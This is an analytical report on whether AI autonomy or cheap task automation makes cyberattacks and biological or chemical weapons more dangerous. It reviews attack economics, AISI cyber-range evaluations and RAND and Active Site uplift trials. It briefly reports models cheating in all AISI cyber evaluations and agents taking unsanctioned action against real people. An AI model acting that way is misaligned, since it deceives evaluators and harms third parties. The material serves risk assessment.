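An exploit takes advantage of a weakness in software. Developing one costs a lot upfront, so criminals need many victims to recover the money. Studying so many victims individually would take too much work, so criminals do the same thing to all of them, such as using ransomware to lock their files and demand payment. Attackers have therefore had to choose between attacking many victims and tailoring attacks to a few.

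Carlini and colleagues expect models to remove that choice. Cheaper exploits would make it worthwhile to attack software with few users. Such software has been fairly safe because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Once an attacker is in, a model can also search each victim's data for whatever is most valuable.

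They are not much worried that models make mistakes. They reason that if 10% of attempts fail because a model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the attack loses 10% of its value. This is true when each attempt targets a separate victim, but errors compound in a single chain because each step depends on the ones before it.

Carlini and colleagues admit that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely. In Herley's spam example, a mass-market spammer whose personalised emails had a success rate 4.5 times higher could spend only two or three thousandths of a cent on personalising each one. Carlini and colleagues found that having a cheap model read half a million emails cost $60 to $100, or between one and two hundredths of a cent each. That is roughly four to ten times too much, and it covers only the reading. But they note that a small model had outperformed the original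 GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price, so a gap of this size may not last long.

One of their assumptions is already out of date. In May 2025 they thought that models were worse than human experts at finding vulnerabilities and would do little for the best-resourced attackers. By October, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers. Better models strengthen the economic argument because they make more kinds of work cheap.

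Adkins and colleagues also argue that an agent can be useful to an attacker without beating people at everything, as long as it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. The Morris worm had speed and scale without judgement, and a person can direct a tool that is more sophisticated than they are. Scope, the range of tasks an agent can cover, is closer to autonomy, since their example is an agent that takes a criminal's order to maximise profit and handles everything else itself.

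Excelling in one dimension may not be enough, however, if something else limits the attack. Herley gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice. A thief who steals passwords a hundred times faster but can't recruit more mules earns hardly any more.

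In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) argues most directly that automation can be dangerous even when it falls short of full autonomy. Koch defines "attack compression" as a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an attacker needs for one or more steps of an intrusion, so it doesn't require automating the complete chain. Koch expects attack compression to expose mid-sized companies that used to be too small to justify a tailored attack.

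Someone who blames autonomy for the danger can reasonably reply that working out what a particular victim would pay most to protect is a decision, and that in the attacks Carlini and colleagues imagine, a model makes it without asking anyone.

### Autonomy in the whole arrangement

That answer leads to a combined view, in which autonomy is a matter of degree and belongs to the whole system of people, models and software. For example, a script might pass work between three models. One ranks organisations by how weak they look, another ranks the data that comes back, and a third drafts a demand for money. The models do narrow jobs in a fixed order, and nobody has explicitly given any of them autonomy.

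When a person worked between these tasks, they read each result and decided whether to go on. Without that person, the software acts on every result, sensible or not, so what happens to the victim depends on a series of judgements that nobody has reviewed. The more such judgements the operation contains, the more autonomous it is as a whole. Something comparable happened in financial markets during the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems interacted faster than people could respond.

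Under the combined view, autonomy depends on how many judgements a system makes that affect the outcome and that nobody could have predicted before the run. This answers the objection that the view makes the word "autonomy" useless because a dishwasher also runs unsupervised. A dishwasher makes practically no such judgements, the Morris worm made very few, and a script that calls language models may make hundreds. An agent that can also change the plan makes more.

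A more serious worry is that the combined view fits any result, so its supporters need to commit to a prediction. The natural one is that danger depends on how much real human review the chain contains, regardless of what its most autonomous component can do. If so, adding a more autonomous agent to a closely supervised operation should change the danger little, while connecting two modest tools with nobody reviewing what passes between them could change it a lot.

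### Three hard cases

We can extend Herley's comparison to get rough numbers for the hard cases. We assume that an attack has 32 steps and that the attacker has $2,800 to spend on labour at $7.25 an hour, and we ignore computing costs and failures.

| Arrangement | Human time per victim | Victims for $2,800 of labour |
|---|---|---|
| A person does all the work in an hour | 60 minutes | 386 |
| An agent asks permission at every step, and the operator considers each request for a minute | 32 minutes | about 720 |
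| An agent asks permission at every step, and the operator approves each request unread in two seconds | about 1 minute | about 21,700 |
| A fixed script or an agent runs unattended | none | no limit from labour |

The fixed script counts against the view that danger requires autonomy, since labour doesn't limit its reach. But it does the same thing to every target and fails wherever a target differs from what its author expected. This mattered less for the Morris worm, which attacked similar machines, and for the attack on the Saudi oil facilities, which were in fixed locations. Russell's narrower claim still looks plausible for varied targets. If he is right, people who attribute the danger to automation have to accept that only a system with some freedom to choose can automate certain tasks.

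An agent that asks permission at every step has almost no autonomy. This limits its danger for mass crime, because an attacker who reads each request carefully can reach no more than twice as many victims as by hand, at least if the manual job takes only an hour. But the agent is still dangerous in the hands of someone who lacks skill rather than time, because a person who could never have carried out the steps can still approve them. One success with a weapon may be enough, so the number of victims per dollar of labour doesn't matter in that case.

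The operator who approves everything without reading it has the same formal control as the careful one, but 30 times the reach. A few lines of code could give the approvals instead. The view that danger comes from autonomy is wrong about this case if "autonomy" means formal permission. If it means who really decides, the view is right about the case but becomes hard to distinguish from the combined view. Supporters of the automation view can explain the case by counting review as one more task, which the careless operator has stopped doing.

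### The sceptical reply

A sceptic may doubt that automating attacks matters much, because attackers already succeed without AI. Koch cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that 81% of intrusions in which a person was at the keyboard involved no malware. Koch also cites OpenAI's finding that malicious users often add AI to their existing methods to move faster, without gaining new capabilities. If getting in was never the hard part, automating it should add little. Herley's work supports the sceptic, since turning access into money is usually much harder than gaining it. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

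Finding good targets is hard too. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. Herley calculates that the attacker must find a sign that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else.

Carlini and colleagues would reply that choosing victims and extracting money are among the jobs that models make cheap. That is a good reply if models can do those jobs well, but it doesn't cover recruiting money mules. Even if the sceptic shows that most attacks succeed without AI, we learn little about uplift, which depends on how many more attacks would succeed with it.

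The sceptic can add that defenders automate too. Adkins and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which AI first helps researchers find flaws, then becomes a routine part of software development, and finally lets organisations repair their own software without waiting for the vendor. They call all of this speculation and acknowledge that AI-enhanced attacks may not develop as they fear.

Attackers and defenders with equally good models may not be able to remove people from the work equally fast. The criminal described by Carlini and colleagues can tolerate a failure rate of 10%, but a hospital that installs an automatically generated repair has to know that it won't break anything. Adkins and colleagues also mention unresolved questions about correctness and legal liability. Defenders therefore have better reasons than attackers to keep the points where a person must approve the work.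 They also have an advantage, because a single repair can protect every user of a program at once.

### Observations that would favour each view

The most informative experiment would keep the model, targets and budget the same and vary only whether the agent, a script or a person picks the next step. If the agent completed many more attacks when it chose for itself, the danger would depend on autonomy. If Russell's narrower claim is right, the difference should be small when targets are alike and grow as they become more varied.

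Similar results from all three would favour the automation view. Evidence that losses rise as single tasks get cheaper, before unattended attack chains become common, would also favour it.

Researchers could test the combined view by measuring how often a person examines intermediate results and sometimes changes course because of them. The view gains support if this measure predicts the number of victims better than whether the operation uses a script or an agent. If the view is right, groups that approve everything without reading it should have about as many victims as groups that never ask for approval.

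The sceptic's position would be strongest if attackers used AI increasingly often while the number of successful attacks and the losses from them stayed flat. But better automated defence could also produce that result, even if AI had made attackers far more capable.

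## Controlled cyber tests: agents working alone and people with AI help

Published tests of AI in cyberattacks mostly follow one of two designs. In one, evaluators give an agent a goal inside a simulated network and let it work alone. In the other, researchers set people a series of hacking challenges and give only some of them AI. Neither design varies whether a person or the AI picks the next step while keeping the model, targets and budget the same, so neither can settle whether autonomy matters.

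Their results also seem to contradict each other. In tests reported in December 2026, two agents compromised a fairly well-protected simulated network in every completed run. But a randomised trial that ended in January 2026 found that AI gave people little measurable help in completing an attack.

### How AISI measures the length of a cyber task

AISI has a collection of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the others. AISI calculates a model's 80% time horizon from its success rates across the collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

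AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. This cap is low compared with the 100 million tokens AISI allows on its simulated networks, where it expects that more would still help. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often on the single tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker who used more tokens could get from the same model. The cap may also distort the trend, since AISI later found that raising such caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

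In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the implied growth per year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend in the spring of 2026. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at the trend's rate of one every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and on every attempt it completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated to take at least eight hours. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time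 at hacking. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, were too short to find out.

Models may also have broken the rules to achieve some of their successes. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes shortcuts, workarounds and explicitly prohibited actions by all five models in the study. A criminal would accept a shortcut, but one that exists only because of how evaluators built the test makes a model look more skilled than it is.

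### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attack and defence, to see whether an agent can carry an attack from one stage to the next. Single tasks don't show this. According to TechInformed's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found at the start of 2026 that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences without people, but that finding was out of date within months.

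The Last Ones, the 32-step attack from the earlier calculations, takes place on a simulated network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

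The second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
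| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Completion rates leave out how far the failed runs got. In its first test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. If every step had been equally likely to stop it, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would have averaged only about 18. The failures came later than that assumption predicts, which suggests that a few hard steps stopped most of the failed runs. Some runs may also have run out of tokens.

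The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets in several ways. The attacker started with access to each network, and AISI had deliberately left a route for it to find. Nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alert had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI wanted its next range to stay difficult for some time. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and use a route through a network when nobody had planted one.

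Two OpenAI models did so the first time AISI used the range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, though AISI thinks it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

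A perfect score on 12 runs doesn't show that a model always succeeds. A model whose true success rate is 78% would still get 12 out of 12 in about one in 20 such tests. But the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also much cheaper than its predecessor. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Some journalists compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the time needed to build a test doesn't show how human attackers would have done on it.

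Several conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the public could not have expected the same performance. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

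AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can get from a foothold to full compromise, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

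AISI made the test harder in one respect by keeping the models off the internet throughout, whereas a real attacker's agent would probably have access. (Access has its own risks. AISI disclosed that agents in a July test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.) AISI describes the Zero Energy results as a floor on the models' abilities. That is fair for skill at moving through an undefended network, but we can't assume the models would do at least as well against a competent security team.

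The lack of a security team matters especially because the Astra models seem to have improved least at evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of single tasks.

| Type of single task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

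The model that solved Zero Energy every time was no better at evasion than the one that never solved it. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones.

The first two rows show that a single-task score predicts little about a whole attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the top on both, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The targets were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern from the arithmetic of long chains. In a smaller example, The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on AISI's hardest single tasks, at 71.4% and 68.6%, but the later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often.

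### How far behind open-weight models are

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. AISI's tests with safeguards off are therefore a better guide to what attackers will have once open-weight models catch up with the models tested than to what the public has today.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by matching each open-weight model to a closed one with similar results, then counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on single tasks as a closed model from four months earlier, and about as well on the ranges as one from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

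The lag may be longer on ranges because long attacks are harder to learn than single tasks, but AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also warns that a model's progress through a range doesn't show whether the model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. This matters for the dispute over autonomy because an attacker could have a person or a script do the planning, but that wouldn't make up for a missing skill.

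AISI ran the next test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July and planned to make open-weight later that month. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 1 of 10 attempts about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to finish it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

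A single completion understates the lag. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. That puts it about five months behind, within the range AISI had found for GLM-5.2. By then, the strongest American models were averaging 28.5 steps. The gap was wider in a separate test on 41 known software vulnerabilities, where the most serious outcome was full control over what the target program runs. The best models achieved this 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

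If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between March and June 2027. But AISI rightly cautions that its measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones from before the jump in spring 2026, so we can't use them to predict how quickly anyone will reproduce that jump.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. But extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the hard steps, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

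### RAND's trial with people

The trial that found little benefit from AI ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND, an American research organisation, conducted it for AISI and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, to attempt three attack chains with or without AI. Participants had up to eight hours. Those with AI used chatbots running models that included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

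In most cases, AI help made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

The groups were small, so AI may have had an effect even though the results weren't significant. Suppose half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, and their completion rate on the easiest chain rose from 20% to 38% with AI. The 95% margin of error on that 18-point gain would be about 20 points either way, too wide to rule out no effect. The trial could easily have missed a benefit that would matter a great deal if thousands of novices had the same access.

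AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them better at every later task. Because every step in a chain must succeed, help concentrated at the start does little to raise the completion rate.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures may also understate how much time AI saved, because they include only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they were probably among the slower ones and would have made the AI group look slower.

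Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues think the refusals made participants less efficient.

### Why the two designs disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. A range test measures how often an agent succeeds, whereas RAND measured uplift, the difference in results between people with AI and people without it. A model could finish every run of an attack and still give an expert no uplift in completion, if the expert would have finished anyway. But this can't explain the results on RAND's harder chains, where almost everyone without AI failed, so AI could have raised completion rates a lot.

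The age of the models explains much more. The best models in the trial dated from August 2025, and no agent had finished The Last Ones by the time the trial ended. The Astra models that solved Zero Energy came out in the autumn of 2026, about a year after those in the trial. At AISI's slower doubling time of 8 months, the length of task a model can complete would nearly triple in a year, and models actually improved much faster than that.

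RAND's result quickly became outdated. In a RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The researchers gave it instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process froze.

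That result is striking, but the models differed in two ways at once. They were newer, and they carried out the work themselves instead of advising a person. RAND's two studies cover only two of the four combinations in this table.

| | A person uses the model as a chatbot | The model works as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2025 | Little measurable uplift, and almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not part of either study |
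| Models from April 2026 | Not part of either study | Solved every challenge in under an hour |

The top-right box would be especially useful for interpreting the trial. If a 2025 model had solved the harder challenges as an agent, the chatbot arrangement would explain the failures in the trial; otherwise, the models weren't good enough. AISI's time horizons make it seem more likely that the agent would have failed. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was newer than any model in the trial, reliably completed only tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes, and technically trained people failed to complete RAND's harder chains in eight hours.

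The trial also suggests that the models did not give good advice at every step. Technical participants should have been much better than novices at using advice, yet almost none of them finished the harder chains either. If the advice had been good throughout, more of them should have succeeded. The models helped novices less in the later steps, but that could be because the advice got worse or because the novices misunderstood good advice, made mistakes in carrying it out or gave up.

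A person can also be a weak step because they work more slowly than an agent. An agent can try something, read the result and try again many times in an hour, while someone using a chatbot has to pass each result back and forth. Even with excellent advice, that person can make far fewer attempts in eight hours. Relaying results probably held participants back too, although we can't tell from these two studies by how much.

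Refusals seem to explain the least. Half of the participants with AI were never refused, yet almost nobody finished the harder chains. Claude Code was a public product when Sperisen and colleagues tested it, and it still solved everything. Refusals may matter more in future trials, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its cyber misuse safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A trial using the public version might therefore find much less uplift than AISI's tests with safeguards off suggest.

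In one case in the follow-up, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low for a fresh target. Neither RAND study included a defender, and Sperisen and colleagues note that contests of this kind leave out the help AI may be giving defenders.

### Autonomy in each design

AISI describes time horizons as a measure of AI autonomy, but as this report uses the term, they measure how capable a model is when it has autonomy. Every model on Zero Energy had the same freedom to choose its own steps. GPT-5.6 Sol used that freedom and never succeeded, while the Astra models succeeded every time. Autonomy alone was not enough, and the differences in the results came from the models' abilities.

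Autonomy may still have mattered. The Last Ones has a fixed route, so somebody who knew the network could in principle write down the order of the steps beforehand. Nobody could have done that for Zero Energy, because AISI had planted no route. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A script with a fixed order of steps could hardly have done the same. The result therefore supports the narrower claim drawn from Russell's argument, that attacks on varied targets need decisions based on information nobody has at the start.

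But a person could have made those decisions. AISI did not test the Astra models with an expert choosing each step, so we don't know whether they succeeded because they chose the steps themselves or because they carried out each step so well. A successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours, about two working days. An expert directing it throughout might get the same result on one network but could not direct many such attacks in a week, so autonomy would still matter for mass attacks.

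The models also had less autonomy in these tests than in some scenarios that worry researchers. AISI chose the network, gave the models access and directed them to attack. None of the runs tested whether a system would pick its own victims or make money from its access.

RAND's trial is only weak evidence that AI is harmless as long as people keep making the decisions, because the participants also kept most of the work. A chatbot can take over some of the analysis, but someone else still has to carry out each action. If danger comes from automating tasks, we would also expect little uplift from an arrangement that automates so few of them, so the trial doesn't count against either view.

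The follow-up can't separate the views either, because Claude Code took over the work and the choice of steps at the same time. But it does show that a human presence can mean little, since the researchers intervened only occasionally, and only to deal with frozen processes. Counting those interventions as human oversight would make the operation seem less autonomous than it was.

An experiment could use a range with no planted route and vary only who picks the next step, with the agent choosing in some runs, an expert in others and a novice in the rest. If the novice's runs went much worse than the agent's own, autonomy would be what puts such attacks within a novice's reach, even if the expert's runs went as well as the agent's. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the computing for 40 runs would come to under $7,000. Supervising 40 runs of that length would take more than 600 hours of people's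 time.

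## Biological and chemical weapons: what published tests show about automating the chain

An agent can carry out a whole computer attack because every step happens on a computer, but a biological or chemical weapon has to exist physically. Official assessments divide the path to such a weapon into broad stages, usually knowledge, materials, production and delivery. Only the knowledge stage consists purely of information. The other stages require premises, equipment and practical skill. They also take time that faster software can't remove, and involve suppliers and regulators who may notice.

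In an invented example where each of the four stages has a 30% chance of success, an attempt succeeds 0.8% of the time. Making the knowledge stage certain raises that to 2.7%, and better knowledge can do no more unless it also helps with the other stages. If good advice also raises the chance of success at each of the other three stages to 50%, the attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, about 15 times the original rate. Disagreements about AI and weapons are mostly about which of these two cases is more realistic.

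### Tests on paper

Models have overtaken specialists on written questions. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models beat people with PhDs by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions and by almost 90% on questions about why an experiment went wrong.

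AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write plans for laboratory work. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. Because this figure compares odds, the AI group was less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

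In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the comparison covered eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets for which experts had provided a baseline, they also beat the experts. The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio nearer 3.4.)

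Models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. As in RAND's cyber studies, the person may have limited the result. This suggests that trials with novices can understate how well a model can answer questions. It doesn't show that autonomy is dangerous, since answering a question involves little choice about what to do next.

The results of AISI's tests of agents from the same period were less impressive. Agents with search and other tools could find the information they needed for a biological design task from quite general instructions. They still struggled to complete the design from start to finish, sometimes because they put the pieces together in the wrong order. Agents' performance on long cyber tasks has jumped since those tests in 2025, which is a reason not to rely on this limitation now.

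### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of AI help in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use AI and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks, three of which made up the core sequence, without human guidance over up to 39 four-hour sessions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

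| Share completing the core sequence | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The experts and the superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, greatly overestimated how well both groups would do. The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of AI than it seems. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three quarters or raised it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

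Measures that count partial progress are more favourable to AI. On one task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, which was a significant difference, although excluding dropouts loses some of the protection that randomisation gives. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people got through in the AI group than in the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

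An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), is too small to add much. It gave a laboratory task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never done such work. Those with an AI model seemed to do somewhat better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

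AISI reports that in its unpublished studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier users did no better. Participants were not randomly assigned to use the model more or less, so both comparisons are weak evidence about whether heavier use helps. Keen participants may ask more questions and also work harder, and participants whose experiments keep failing may ask more questions because of the failures.

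Active Site's trial was easier than real-world work in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, so the trial didn't test whether they could get materials or set up a workplace. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and no teacher or colleagues to ask.

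### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many readers took the trial to show that tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down, protects against misuse. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later went through the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where they had failed (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

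A reanalysis looked at one task that begins with a choice people can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had a choice and a method that could have worked. Many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original count implied a rate of 21% (12 of 56), which made clumsy laboratory work seem to explain most of the failures.

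The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This weakens the argument that hands-on skill is a barrier but does not refute it, because 17 of the 29 people who got the computer work right still failed. No one has published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so we don't know how much the completion rate would have risen with better advice.

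### What developers say about their own models

Developers test models for weapons-related abilities before release and publish the results in system cards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such test, which Anthropic ran that year. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI had run a planning study in early 2024 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, but the gains from AI were not statistically significant.

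Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. News reports sometimes confuse "could not rule out" with "found", which is a much stronger finding.

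By 2026, Anthropic's judgements had become firmer. It now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model reaches CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic wrote that this judgement had become much less clear than before with the earlier Mythos 5, and that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

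A model can reach CB-1 even though novices with AI did so poorly in the Active Site trial, partly because the models are a year newer than those in the trial. It is also partly because a threshold finding is a judgement based on written tests and expert opinion, whereas the trial measured what people managed to do. No published laboratory trial has shown that a model at CB-1 enables a novice to complete all the work.

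Outsiders also find the CB-2 judgement hard to check. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and noted that the judgement depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for that threshold dated from May 2026, several months before Mythos 5.1. Developers can't repeat a slow test for every model when the experts it needs are scarce, so the uncertainty Anthropic reports will probably persist.

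### Does hands-on skill still decide the outcome?

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to refer to several skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Routine laboratory technique takes weeks or months to learn, and many students learn it every year. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills, so it is a mistake to rely on attackers' inexperience as a defence.

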